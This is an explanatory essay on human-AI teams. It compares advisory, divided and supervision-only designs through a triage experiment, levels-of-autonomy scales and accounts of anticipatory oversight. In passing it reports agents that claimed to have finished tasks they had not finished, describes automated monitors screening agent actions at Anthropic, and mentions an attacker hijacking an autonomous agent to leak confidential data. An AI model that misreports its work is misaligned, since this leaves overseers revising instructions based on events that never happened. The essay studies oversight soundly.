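# Humans as supervisors in human-AI teams: what is lost when agents make all the decisions

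## Ways of dividing decisions between people and agents

A human-agent team consists of people and software agents that share a task. An agent is software that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal with some independence. It may sort incoming patients, steer a vehicle or answer a manager's mail. The team's designer has to settle who makes which decisions. People can make every decision with agents as advisers, people and agents can each make some of the decisions, or agents can make all of them while people watch, ask for explanations and adjust the agents for next time.

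Much of the vocabulary for comparing these arrangements comes from *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (2021), which reports an experiment on medical triage, the sorting of patients by the care they need. Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues simulated an emergency unit during a pandemic, with too few beds for everyone, and had health professionals work beside an agent under each of the three arrangements in turn. They wrote that the obvious disadvantage of having agents make all the decisions is that people only supervise. How serious that is depends on what a supervisor can do, and people use "supervisor" for roles with quite different amounts of power.

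### What counts as making a decision

Decision authority is the power to settle what happens in a particular case before it happens. A doctor who writes a hospital's triage rules influences thousands of admissions but does not decide any of them. A colleague who reviews the night's admissions the next morning may find mistakes, but does not decide those admissions either, because the patients already have beds.

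A person who receives advice can ignore it, so they keep the authority to decide. Approval divides that authority, because one party picks the action and the other accepts or rejects it. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) distinguish approving from consulting in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* with the example of an agent that researches and writes a report. The user is a consultant if the agent asks what she wants from the report, and an approver if it chooses a casual document in bullet points and asks her to confirm.

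An override is the power to stop or change a decision that the agent has already made. If the person does nothing, the agent's decision takes effect, whereas an action that needs approval would not go ahead. Someone who only watches can see the decision and perhaps ask about it, but can't change it.

Some decisions are also about who decides. The task list by van der Waa and colleagues includes allocating a case to a person or an agent, and changing that allocation later. A nurse who leaves a patient to the agent, for example, has decided that the agent will choose that patient's care. The list also separates ordinary decisions from moral ones, which involve values or ethical guidelines.

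### Three designs and one bed

In the advisory design, people make every decision. Agents give them advice, the reasons for it, and statistics such as a patient's chance of survival under each kind of care. Van der Waa and colleagues call this data-driven decision support.

In the design called "dynamic task allocation", agents make the ordinary decisions and people make the moral ones. The agent allocates the decisions, so it needs a model of human values good enough to recognise a moral decision, but not necessarily to make one. People can change the allocation at any time.

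In the supervision-only design, called "supervised autonomy", agents make all the decisions, including moral ones. Before the task, the designers ask people about their values and turn the answers into rules for the agents, a procedure called value elicitation. During the task, people observe and may request explanations. Afterwards, they can repeat the elicitation and change the rules.

Suppose two patients need intensive care and one bed is left. Under the advisory design, the nurse decides who gets it. The agent in the experiment could give her only limited help with this choice, because its advice came from ten non-experts who had assigned care to each of 16 patients with no limit on beds. It recommended the care they had chosen most often, or their next choice if no place remained. If they had most often chosen intensive care for both patients, the agent would recommend the last bed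 for each of them.

Under the divided design, the agent recognises the clash, hands both patients to the human doctor and keeps placing everyone else. If a third patient needs intensive care and there is still no bed, the agent hands that patient to the doctor as well.

For the experiment the researchers reduced this to arithmetic, and they used the same arithmetic for the supervision-only agent:

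Score = base score + elicited score

The base score was 3 for severe symptoms, 2 for average and 1 for mild. The elicited score came from a questionnaire on which each professional could favour patients by age (above or below 60), profession (medical or not), gender, and whether they had children. Each preference added 0.25 for patients in the favoured group and subtracted 0.25 for everyone else, while "no priority" changed nothing. A total of 2.5 or more meant intensive care, 1.5 up to 2.5 meant the general ward, and below 1.5 meant home.

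A nurse might favour patients under 60 and patients with children, and have no other preference. A severely ill man of 70 without children then scores 3 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 2.5, and a woman of 45 with children and average symptoms scores 2 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 2.5. Both qualify for intensive care, and they tie. The divided agent passes the decision to the nurse, while the supervision-only agent gives the bed to whichever patient comes first. The nurse can ask that agent for an explanation and answer the questionnaire differently next time, but the other patient goes without the bed. It is also hard to say that the agent applied her values, since the people who built it chose the tie-breaking rule and no item on the questionnaire covered it.

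The divided agent in the experiment followed a narrower rule than the design's general description implies, handing a decision to a person only when patients' scores were equal. If two patients with scores of 3.5 and 2.5 both needed the bed, the general description would send the decision to a person, but under the published rule the agent would apparently have made it.

### Supervision with and without an override

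The supervisors in the triage study could not step in. They influenced the agent only through prior control, which means setting, before a task, the values, rules or limits that the agent will follow. People usually use "supervisor" for someone who can stop what she is supervising, but the word covers both a driving instructor with her own brake pedal and a nurse who can watch and question the triage agent but cannot move a patient, even though these two roles have very little in common.

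A supervisor who can override an agent makes the final decision on every case she reviews in time, whether she reverses the agent's choice or lets it stand. Her team is therefore closer to the divided design than to the supervision-only one. But if the agent places patients faster than she can read their files, she decides only the few cases she happens to look at, and for the rest she is in the same position as a supervisor with no override.

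Many arguments about supervision confuse the two forms. Someone may defend letting agents decide because they are fast, and then reassure doubters that a person can always step in. But a person can step in only if the agent pauses long enough, which gives up some of the speed. Critics make the opposite mistake when they blame a supervisor for failing to stop a decision that she had no power to stop.

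### What supervisors do

Engineers have long studied how a person can direct a machine without operating it moment to moment. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed ways for people to control remote underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms with more or less automation. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used the term supervisory control for an arrangement in which a person gives an order, a computer near the work carries it out using its own sensors, and the person intervenes when something goes wrong.

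In *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, Sheridan (1984) wrote that the supervisor plans the task, teaches the machine by giving it commands, monitors the execution, discovers when the machine has failed or finished, intervenes, and learns from accumulated experience. Intervening could mean handling an emergency, taking over by hand or reprogramming the machine. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) reduce the list to five functions by treating the discovery of failures as part of monitoring. They place planning and teaching before the agent starts, monitoring and intervening while it runs, and learning after it stops.

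If people cannot intervene, they can still plan, teach and learn as before. They can also still monitor, but for a different purpose, because a supervisor who notices a bad decision can only remember it for the next round of teaching. In the triage study, the teaching consisted of value elicitation, and what the supervisor saw during one session was supposed to improve her elicitation answers before the next.

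Baum and colleagues expect the emphasis to shift in this direction for AI agents in general. Their example is an agent that manages a research-group leader's correspondence and handles dozens of items an hour. If she reviews every reply, she loses the time the agent was saving her, but an occasional look at the overall pattern is too coarse to ensure that her commitments to particular people are kept. They propose that she write down rules, values and limits in advance, inspect the results and revise. She would also specify when the agent must stop and hand a matter back to her, so she would still make some decisions herself.

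As early as 1983, the US National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* described operators with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Sheridan compared the supervisor to a manager of human subordinates. In *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (2020), a reprint of his survey of the years 1940 to 1985, he observed that artificial intelligence researchers were already working to automate planning. He suggested that the one final role for people might be deciding on value, "what is good and what is not". The supervision-only design comes close to that division of labour, since the nurse says whom to favour and the agent does the rest.

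### Two scales

Sheridan and Verplank also proposed ten levels of automation. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not, and never meant the levels as guidance for designers. At level 1 the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options and then a recommendation, which the person can reject. At level 5 the computer acts if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person stops it in time. From level 7 up it acts on its own. It always reports what it did at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only when it chooses to at level 9. At level 10 the computer also decides whether to act at all. Level 6 is therefore the highest level at which the person supervising can override the computer.

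Feng and colleagues built their scale for present-day AI agents and named its five levels after the role of the user.

- An operator does the planning and calls on the agent for help.
- A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over the agent's part at any point.
- A consultant gives feedback and preferences to an agent that does most of the work, and can ask for changes but may have no way to take control.
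- An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential.
- An observer can read the agent's activity logs. She keeps an emergency off switch and has no other means of involvement.

The three triage designs fit on these scales roughly as follows.

| Design | Ten levels of automation | User role |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | About 4 | Operator |
| Divided | 1 for cases that go to people, 6 for cases the agent keeps | Collaborator |
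| Supervision-only | 7 | Observer |

No single number on the scale of human involvement fits the divided design, because the agent's independence changes from one patient to the next. The supervision-only design fits the observer's role well but not perfectly. Its published description mentions no off switch. Such a switch could stop the triage agent but could not give the bed to the other patient, and someone else would then have to place everyone still waiting. However, the supervisors could regularly rewrite the agent's values between tasks, which the scale does not measure because it covers only involvement during a task.

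A team's place on either scale is a choice. Feng and colleagues make this their main argument. They define autonomy as how far designers intend an agent to operate without its user, so even a very capable agent can be required to consult someone before each action. To illustrate this, they describe the same imaginary agent, with the same model and tools, at all five levels.

Neither scale shows how much human involvement is enough. That standard is usually called meaningful human control, a term from the debate over autonomous weapons. It has no generally accepted definition. One definition requires that people be able to influence an automated system in an informed way and in time, and that they be answerable for what it does. A well-known philosophical definition instead requires that the system respond to human reasons and that its actions trace back to someone who understands it.

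Meaningful control may not require people to decide individual cases. Van der Waa and colleagues cite a NATO research group's account in which control can take effect hours or months later, for example through choices made while preparing a mission or designing a system. They also accept that a team could be under meaningful control when its agents produce all the actions, provided that its behaviour fits human values and ethical guidelines and that the people in it experience control. The professionals who supervised the triage agent did not experience control.

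## The case for agents deciding and people supervising

The supervision-only design may still be a good one, even though professionals lack control under it. Triage exists for patients, and a patient may do better with a quick decision from an agent than with a later one from a nurse who feels in charge. Defenders of the design argue that waiting for a person can do harm, that the person is sometimes out of reach, and that some teams have far more agents than anyone could direct. They also argue that people who stop deciding cases can keep control by exercising it earlier, through the instructions they give.

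### When waiting does harm

In the simulated emergency unit, patients got no care until someone decided where to send them, and their condition worsened while they waited. Van der Waa and colleagues therefore treated the speed of decisions as a moral matter in itself. Suppose 40 patients arrive every hour and a nurse needs two minutes to place each one. She can place 30 an hour, so ten are still waiting after one hour and 20 after two. Even if she judges every case well, some patients may die while they wait. An agent that decides almost at once would keep this queue from forming.

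The relevant comparison is between the agent's decision now and the nurse's decision later. Even if the agent's judgement is somewhat worse, which is an empirical question, patients benefit whenever the delay would harm them more than the nurse's better judgement would help them. One professional, who could have taken patients back from the agent under the divided design, reasoned in much this way and deliberately left them with the agent so that they would get care earlier.

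The experiment leaves unclear how much the speed is worth. The researchers sped up the patients' decline and recovery, and they made the supervision-only agent wait a fixed time before each decision. They reported what the professionals thought of each design, but not how many simulated patients died under it. The argument for speed also applies only to decisions that can't wait. Van der Waa and colleagues give the example of missile defence, where a person may be too slow to decide at all. A manager's mail can usually wait an hour, so an agent that answers it saves her some work but doesn't prevent a dangerous delay.

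Their example of poor communication is search and rescue underground. A robot that needs approval to enter a collapsed passage has to stop if its radio can't reach the surface. Even a working link may have room for only a short status message, not everything a person would need to judge the situation. For such conditions, van der Waa and colleagues recommend minimal explanations, which list the features that weighed most in a decision. People can read these quickly, but they don't learn why the features mattered.

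A broken link is a reason to let agents decide while they are out of contact. It does not justify the full supervision-only design, because people could take the decisions back once contact returns.

### More agents than people can direct

Military researchers were planning for teams in which machines outnumber people before today's AI agents existed. In *Trust in Sparse Supervisory Control*, Lange, Verbancsics and colleagues (2013) wanted to "invert the ratio" of operators to unmanned vehicles, so that one operator would oversee several vehicles instead of one or more operators steering a single vehicle. They compared this operator to a military commander, who sets the objectives, makes sure the crews understand her intent, and watches for decisions that depart from it, while the crews steer the ships.

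They also saw a danger that an operator might misread a correct but unfamiliar tactic found by a team of learning vehicles, and interrupt it. Defenders of the supervision-only design can therefore argue against the override as well, because a supervisor with too many agents to follow closely may stop the wrong ones.

Software agents have since taken the ratio much further. On 17 September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, published figures on the agents that help it build new models. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that in August about 30,000 of these agents were running at once on the company's main internal platform, doing research and engineering tasks. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. If people had spent ten seconds on each decision, they would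 have needed about 2.8 million hours, equivalent to more than 16,000 people working full time for the month.

Anthropic has software do most of this checking. An automated monitor screens every action before the agent carries it out, usually within seconds. In August it blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in total. A second system analyses what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of the most serious cases each week reach a person.

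All of these figures come from Anthropic, and they describe an arrangement in which people still do more than supervise. The company says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. By its definition, quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, this means the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. People are more closely involved in the rest, and Anthropic says that Claude works fully autonomously in none of the areas it measured. The figures do show that people could not approve every decision at this scale, so a company that wants this many agents has to leave most decisions to the agents or to other software.

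Whether it should want this many is a separate matter, because the number of agents is also a choice. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the company's reason for delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, which is that doing so speeds up its work. People who check that work then become the slow part. The technology news site The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, and connects this with Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster:

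Overall speed-up = 1 / (share of time not sped up + share sped up ÷ its speed-up)

If human review takes a tenth of the total time, even agents that finish everything else instantly make the process only ten times faster. A developer can speed it up further only by shortening the review, sharing it among more people or dropping it. This explains why companies feel pressure to take people out of individual decisions, but it isn't evidence that they can do so safely.

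### How answers become a rule

If agents make every decision during the task, people can influence those decisions only through what they tell the agents beforehand. Value elicitation is one way to collect those instructions. In the triage study, each patient started with a base score of 3, 2 or 1, and each preference on the questionnaire raised or lowered that score by 0.25. A patient needed a score of 2.5 for intensive care or 1.5 for the ward.

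Suppose the doctor gives priority to patients under 60, medical workers and parents, and has no preference on gender. Two patients arrive: a 70-year-old retired teacher without children and a 40-year-old nurse with children. The table shows where the agent sends each of them, first with their actual symptoms and then with symptoms one grade milder.

| Patient | Symptoms | Score | Care |
|---|---|---|---|
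| Retired teacher | Severe | 3 − 0.75 = 2.25 | Ward |
| Nurse | Average | 2 + 0.75 = 2.75 | Intensive care |
| Retired teacher | Average | 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 | Home |
| Nurse | Mild | 1 + 0.75 = 1.75 | Ward |

The nurse gets the intensive-care bed even though the teacher is sicker. The doctor can watch this happen, but she can only change her answers for the next round.

But she did influence what happened to him. If she had answered "no priority" on profession, the teacher would have scored 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 and the nurse 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, and both would have qualified for intensive care. Some philosophers define meaningful human control by whether a system responds to, or tracks, human reasons. According to Baum and colleagues, a system tracks a reason if changing the reason would change its behaviour. The triage agent passes this test for the doctor's answer about medical workers.

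The best argument for counting prior control as real control is that each preference on the questionnaire changes the score of every patient who comes in, while a doctor who decides case by case affects one patient at a time. The rule also exists before any patient arrives, so a hospital's ethics committee could read it and object in advance, which is impossible with a decision that a tired doctor will make at four in the morning. The doctor may not feel this influence as control, though.

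### What the doctor did not foresee

The obvious objection is that people can't tell what their answers imply. The doctor may have thought that giving priority to medical workers meant letting a nurse go first when two patients need the same bed. But the thresholds in the published rule don't depend on how many beds are free, so the agent sends the severely ill teacher to the ward even if intensive-care beds are empty.

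Her three preferences together can also deny a severely ill patient intensive care, which no two of them can do. With any two, such a patient scores at least 2.5, which is enough for intensive care. The nurse in the earlier example favoured only patients under 60 and parents, and her two patients, a man of 70 with severe symptoms and a woman of 45 with average ones, tied at 2.5. If she also favours medical workers and neither patient is one, both drop to 2.25 and lose intensive care, even if no medical worker is waiting for the bed.

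The questionnaire gave her no way to tell the agent that one preference mattered more than another. It also left out general fitness, which the professionals could see on their screens and which affected how a patient's health changed.

Simulation could catch some of these surprises. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest that agents explain the consequences of an instruction by showing how they would behave under it. The doctor could then see that the severely ill teacher would go to the ward before this happened to a real patient. However, simulation helps only with the kinds of case that someone thinks to simulate, and Lange and colleagues doubted that designers could anticipate every situation an autonomous system would meet.

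One of their experiments shows how instructions can stop working when conditions change. Seven simulated vehicles patrolled a square area. When threats appeared at random along any of the four sides, a fixed script did as well as a policy that the vehicles had learned. When the threats came from only two sides, the learned policy did significantly better. With eleven vehicles, the learned policy let no threats through, while the script gained almost nothing from the extra vehicles. But the learned policy was a neural network whose tactics the researchers found hard to interpret, so a supervisor would have had more trouble working out what to correct in it than in the script.

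### When another round helps

The reply to the objection is that nobody has to get the rule right the first time. The doctor watches, notices that the teacher went to the ward, and changes her answers. After several rounds the rule should come closer to what she wants.

Letting an agent decide while a person supervises works well when the agent files a manager's mail. The agent handles many messages a day, so mistakes soon show up. When the manager finds a message in the wrong folder the same afternoon, she moves it back, corrects the rule and loses a few minutes.

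It works much less well in triage. Improving the questionnaire afterwards doesn't help a teacher who has already died on the ward. The doctor may also never learn what happened to a patient whom the agent sent home. For patients who stay, she sees only the result of the care they received. She can't see how the teacher would have done in intensive care, so she may not be able to tell even from a death that the rule was wrong.

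Rare mistakes are another problem. Suppose a flaw in the rule affects one patient in 50. In a round of 16 patients, the number in the experiment, the chance that it affects anyone is only about 28% (1 − 0.98¹⁶). In a round of 1,000 it will almost certainly affect someone, but by the end it will have affected about 20. The expected number of wrong decisions before a correction is the rate of the flaw multiplied by the number of cases in a round. A faster agent handles more cases in the same time, so its supervisor has to review it more often to keep that number the same, which uses up some of the time saved by not deciding.

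The triage study did not test whether repeated rounds improve the rule. The professionals answered the questionnaire once, before they worked under the divided design, and the supervision-only agent used the same answers. Van der Waa and colleagues report no later round in which anyone changed their answers, so the professionals judged prior control without having made the revisions that are supposed to make up for its mistakes.

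### Anticipatory oversight

The most developed defence of prior control is the account by Baum and colleagues of what they call anticipatory oversight, in which a person sets the terms on which an agent will act and revises them after seeing the results. They call those terms a normative agenda. For the agent that handles a research-group leader's correspondence, the agenda would contain four kinds of instruction:

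- purposes, such as answering routine messages and arranging meetings
- limits on what the agent may do, and on the data and people it may deal with
- considerations to weigh when no rule settles the matter, such as her commitment to her students
- conditions under which the agent must hand a matter back to her, for instance when it is very uncertain

Developers who use coding agents already write instructions of roughly this sort. Baum and colleagues explain why some instructions have to come first. They distinguish immediate reasons, such as a slot in the diary being taken, from broader ones, such as plans, values and the duties of a role. A self-driving car may brake and merge perfectly and still fail a passenger who mainly wants to get home safely, because it drives as if speed mattered most to her.

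The correspondence agent can fail in the same way. Over a week it declines many meetings, each for a sensible reason. Most of the refusals go to students, because they tend to ask at short notice, and the group leader ends up neglecting people she is supposed to supervise. She might have agreed to every refusal if she had approved them one at a time. An agent that weighs her commitment to students from the start may avoid this pattern, and if it doesn't, she can spot it when she reviews the week. Prior control may therefore work better here than case-by-case approval, which is a stronger argument for letting agents decide than the argument from speed.

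A manager can often leave such commitments unsaid when she delegates to a person, because that person has picked them up through training and conversation. Baum and colleagues think that AI agents have no reliable equivalent of this background, so people have to write more down. Lange and colleagues earlier made a similar point about commanders, who share a language and an education with human crews but not with unmanned vehicles.

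Baum and colleagues accept that the group leader can't foresee everything, so they don't ask her for a complete list of rules. They expect her to discover some of her values only when she sees the agent violate them. Many of her instructions should hold only by default. For example, the agent may normally decline unsolicited requests from journalists, but not when the journalist is an old collaborator.

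They set three conditions for the technology. The first, articulability, is that people must be able to express the agenda as reasons that can outweigh one another and have exceptions. The second, inspectability, is that a person can compare the agent's conduct, including patterns across many actions, with the agenda in a form she can understand and has time to read. The third, modifiability, is that her revisions reach the agent reliably and soon enough to affect what she reviews next.

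The triage agent would meet these conditions only in part. It does best on modifiability, since changing one answer changes one rule. It explained individual decisions, but a supervisor who wondered whether it was sending mostly older patients home would apparently have had to keep count herself. It fails on articulability because each preference is worth 0.25 whatever else is true of the patient, so the doctor can't say that parenthood should count only between equally ill patients. The professionals' poor opinion of prior control therefore partly reflects how crude this version of it was.

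A written agenda also needs mechanisms that make the agent follow it. Baum and colleagues describe three kinds, which they expect to work together. Developers can train the agent to respond to the reasons in the agenda, build limits into how it makes decisions, and add outside controls such as restricted network access and monitors that call in a person.

Baum and colleagues take seriously the objection that this could produce an illusion of control. An organisation can write an agenda, schedule reviews and file the records without anyone affecting what the agent does. They reply that their conditions make such a pretence easier to detect, but admit that nothing in their account prevents it. Real oversight also takes regular time and attention, and they expect it to fail if the person doing it has no support.

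Their account doesn't go as far as defending the supervision-only design, because it keeps a way for people to step in. They present advance instructions as a complement to intervention, and the conditions for handing a matter back determine when the agent must involve a person during the task. A triage agent built this way could have stopped and asked about the teacher.

Baum and colleagues' account doesn't settle the argument from scale either. It covers only one person supervising one or more agents, and they say it would need further work to cover agents that negotiate jointly, several people who share the oversight, or an institution as supervisor. A company with thousands of agents on a shared platform is likely to face at least one of these.

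They also doubt that present agents meet the three conditions in any demanding sense. They cite, among other evidence, a study in which researchers tried to make working agents fail and catalogued eleven kinds of failure. Some agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the computer showed that they had not. A supervisor who relied on those reports would have revised her instructions based on things that never happened. Baum and colleagues conclude that if high-risk agents need this kind of oversight and can't yet support it, people should hold off deploying them until they can.

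## The case for people keeping the decisions

Until agents can support the kind of oversight that Baum and colleagues describe, someone else has to make the decisions, and the simplest choice is the person who would have supervised the agents. Under the advisory design, she makes every decision with an agent's advice, and so keeps several things that a supervisor loses.

### What a supervisor loses

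Suppose a severely ill man arrives and his daughter tells the nurse that he has always said he would refuse a ventilator. The triage agent's rule doesn't take this into account. A nurse who makes the decision can act on what the daughter said, and so can a supervisor with an override, if she hears it in time. A supervisor without an override can't stop the agent from sending him to intensive care.

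Some of this loss remains even when a person can override the agent. Someone watching a screen has less reason to look for facts than someone who has to decide, and may never speak to the daughter.

The facts of a situation can change what the right decision is. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) retells a case from Afghanistan. Taliban fighters are shooting from the roof of a small apartment building, and American soldiers don't know whether civilians are inside. They can destroy the building, go in after the fighters, or withdraw. The laws of war require them to spare civilians and keep harm proportionate, but these rules are little help until the soldiers know more about the building. Someone who sets rules in advance has more time to think than someone who decides on the spot, but knows less about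 the situation.

However, people don't always make good use of what they know about a case. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) explores AI agents that would speak for patients who can no longer speak for themselves. It cites earlier research in which human proxies often reinterpreted or overrode the patient's wishes under stress or conflict. The daughter or the nurse might do the same.

A person who makes the decisions can also refuse, for example by declining to send the retired teacher to the ward, whatever the score is. A supervisor can do the same only if she can override the agent. Without an override, she can quit if she comes to think the rule is unjust, but the agent will keep applying it.

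Control over timing is harder to recover. A nurse may hold the last bed for ten minutes because an ambulance crew has radioed ahead. The supervision-only agent in the triage study acted after a fixed wait, so a supervisor who could cancel its decisions would still have to work to its schedule unless she could also make it wait longer. Most forms of supervision therefore involve this loss, although waiting also does harm in triage.

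Finally, a person who decides can change her mind. A doctor who fills in the questionnaire on Monday is deciding in advance about patients who arrive on Friday. If one of them makes her realize she was wrong, she can correct the rule for the next round, but she can help that patient only if she has an override and the agent's action is reversible.

*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies economists' general account of this problem to AI decision support: no contract can cover every contingency, so a great deal depends on who has the right to decide what it leaves open. In the triage study, the programmers used that right when they chose the tie-breaking rule.

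Some evidence suggests that people who use agents every day care more about the terms they set beforehand than about what the agent does on its own. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) examined posts by users of OpenClaw, an agent that people configure, leave to run and check afterwards. The study sorted the values users raised into six groups, and in four of them the posts concentrated on what the user configures rather than what the agent does without the user. This is weak support for prior control, because people who can't easily step in during a run have good reason to discuss the settings, which they can change.

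### Whether moral decisions belong to people

The losses described so far are practical, and better technology might reduce some of them. Van Diggelen and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the triage study, make an argument that doesn't depend on how well an agent performs. They define a moral decision as one that affects human values, including life, privacy and safety. They write that machines can't perform moral tasks as people do because they lack the evolutionary background and can't appreciate the emotional impact of a choice. They conclude that people must be able to make all the moral decisions, with none left to machines.

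This is stricter than the position in the triage study, which allowed that a team could be under meaningful human control even if its agents took every action.

The argument also assumes that nobody can decide a moral matter properly without appreciating its emotional impact, and this is its weakest step. A proxy under stress may feel the impact of a choice very strongly and choose worse because of it, for example by overriding the patient's wishes. An agent that feels nothing could still follow a good rule. A defender might answer that only someone capable of regret is entitled to decide who gets the last bed, even if an agent's decisions would be better for patients. Many people find this view plausible for life-and-death decisions, but it is much less plausible for others that the definition covers, such as how high a surveillance drone should fly over people's homes.

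It is also hard to say what counts as making a decision. Van Diggelen and colleagues allow machines to carry out moral decisions that people have already made. A guided torpedo doesn't decide anything when it hits its target, because someone decided when they launched it. The case is less clear for a naval mine that explodes when it recognises a certain type of ship by its sound, and less clear still for an unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat. The researchers say that no sharp line exists, so experts have to judge whether the machine has some freedom in interpreting its orders.

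Freedom of interpretation can't be the whole test. By that test alone, the triage agent looks like the torpedo, because its arithmetic leaves it no freedom and it would merely carry out what the doctor decided when she answered the questionnaire. But she had no idea that her answers would send a severely ill teacher to the ward, and it would be odd to say that she decided it. When discussing how to evaluate a team, Van Diggelen and colleagues add the missing condition that people who exercise prior control must be able to predict the moral situation accurately enough. Things went wrong because the doctor couldn't do this, not because the agent lacks feeling.

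They concede that if all the values in a machine's moral model come from people, one might argue that people indirectly control its decisions. This may be the only workable form of control for highly capable machines in complex settings. They also accept that the Goalkeeper, a naval gun system that shoots down missiles, can fire without a person's decision in open waters, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm.

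Eight soldiers tried a virtual search-and-rescue mission in which a team of three soldiers worked with five dog-shaped robots. During the exercise and at a workshop a week later, they said that people should remain responsible and that human judgement was still critical for sorting the wounded. But several didn't want control if it meant approving many of the robot's activities. In response, the researchers added a requirement to limit communication and suggested giving people more control in advance as one way to meet it.

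Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that people should make the moral decisions. Machines could still make the rest, so the argument doesn't fully support the advisory design.

### Whether risk grows as people give up control

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the more control a user gives up to an AI agent, the more risks to people arise. This applies whether or not a decision is a moral one. To show this, they arrange agents on five levels. At the lowest, the AI model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths. At the third, it chooses tools and how to use them, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest, it writes new code and runs it.

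Mitchell and colleagues then examined 14 values, drawing on research, product marketing, industry surveys and news reports. For nine of them, including safety, security and privacy, they concluded that risk rises with autonomy. For the other five (assistance, efficiency, equity, relevance and sustainability), they found that benefits could rise as well.

Mitchell and colleagues are mainly concerned that the limits people set are fixed, while an agent that writes its own code can keep creating processes outside them. At lower levels of autonomy, developers control what code the agent can reach, so they can block it from contacting outsiders. At the top level, the agent may open a breach that no developer foresaw. An attacker who hijacks it could make it send out confidential information, then use that information to damage the user's reputation or finances and to find more targets. They see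 no clear benefit from full autonomy to weigh against these harms, and conclude that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. They prefer agents that leave people some control.

The argument is weakest where it moves from rising risk to a worse result. The analysis shows which way each risk moves but not by how much, and it relies on judgement, not measured harms. When risks and benefits rise together, someone has to compare them to decide where to stop, and *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) sets out how. A person who would delegate any problem to an agent needs complete trust in its beliefs if its values match hers exactly, and nearly perfect agreement on values if they don't. But she can reasonably delegate one kind of problem to an agent whose values differ moderately from hers, provided it is sufficiently more accurate or can do sufficiently more than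 she can. This agrees with Mitchell and colleagues about unlimited delegation, but it leaves room for an agent that makes every decision within one narrow task, as the triage agent did.

Mitchell and colleagues argue only against fully autonomous agents, which they define as agents that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. The triage agent placed every patient without asking anyone, but it would rank far below the top of their scale because it followed a fixed formula. A coding agent that writes and runs a program could rank much higher, even if its user decided what the program was for and whether to keep it. The scale mostly measures an agent's freedom over how it works rather than its decision authority.

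The part of their case that bears on supervision is about the ability to say no. They recall a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the error only by checking different warning systems against one another. The example supports keeping a person between a warning and a nuclear launch, but it doesn't show that the person must make every earlier decision too. Requiring a person's approval, or letting a person override the system in time, would serve the same purpose.

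Mitchell and colleagues describe a danger in which safe-looking actions combine to cause harm. A person who says yes or no to each step could miss it, as could the group leader who approves every refusal.

### The value of deciding for its own sake

People may value making a decision themselves even when it brings them no better result. Economists call this the intrinsic value of a decision right. It is hard to measure because a person who insists on deciding may simply believe that she will do better than anyone else.

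*The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) measured how much money people would give up to keep control. Participants chose between betting that they would answer a quiz question correctly and betting that a partner would answer a different one correctly. Separately, they estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Someone who gave herself a 60% chance and her partner 70% should have bet on her partner if she only wanted the money. Based on their own estimates, participants would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time if they had cared only about money, but they actually did so 64.9% of the time. The average participant was willing to sacrifice between 8% and 15% of expected earnings from the bets to keep control.

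Because the researchers used each participant's own estimates, overconfidence can't easily explain the difference. It does explain part of a larger difference reported in the 2012 working-paper version of *The Control Premium*. Participants were 20% more likely to choose control than people who judged the odds accurately and maximised their earnings would be, and 34% of that deviation could be explained only by the wish for control.

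Other experiments support this. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites Owens and colleagues and a standard reference on the subject, *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014), for the finding that people want to keep control even at a material loss. In experiments in France and Japan, Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) tested whether the motive was a desire for power, for independence from others or for self-reliance. Participants in both countries valued control, and only self-reliance had a significant effect. If this carries over to work with agents, being able to override an agent may not give people what they want, because it gives them power over the agent while the agent still makes the decisions.

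A different result suggests that a little influence may be enough. According to *Don't patronize me!*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were unwilling to use algorithms that predicted far better than they did, unless they could slightly change the prediction. An advisory design and an override both easily meet this condition. A questionnaire filled in beforehand might not, because it changes the rule but gives the person no say over a particular result.

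In a later, similar experiment, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025, *Delegating in the Age of AI*) had the same participants decide separately whether to delegate to an AI agent and to a human agent. They delegated too little to both, even after learning that the agents performed better than they did. They were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human, which suggests that they held back more because they wanted to decide for themselves than because they distrusted AI.

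How much people want to keep decisions for themselves varies. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025) reports three experiments in which 841 participants weighed control against better outcomes in financial and romantic decisions. They valued both, but how much they valued each depended on the context. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), people considering AI agents for everyday life and work judged separately how much work an agent should do and who should make the important decisions. Some of the value they saw in an activity came from taking part in it. A person who enjoys planning holidays could therefore lose something by leaving the planning to an agent, even if the agent planned a perfect holiday.

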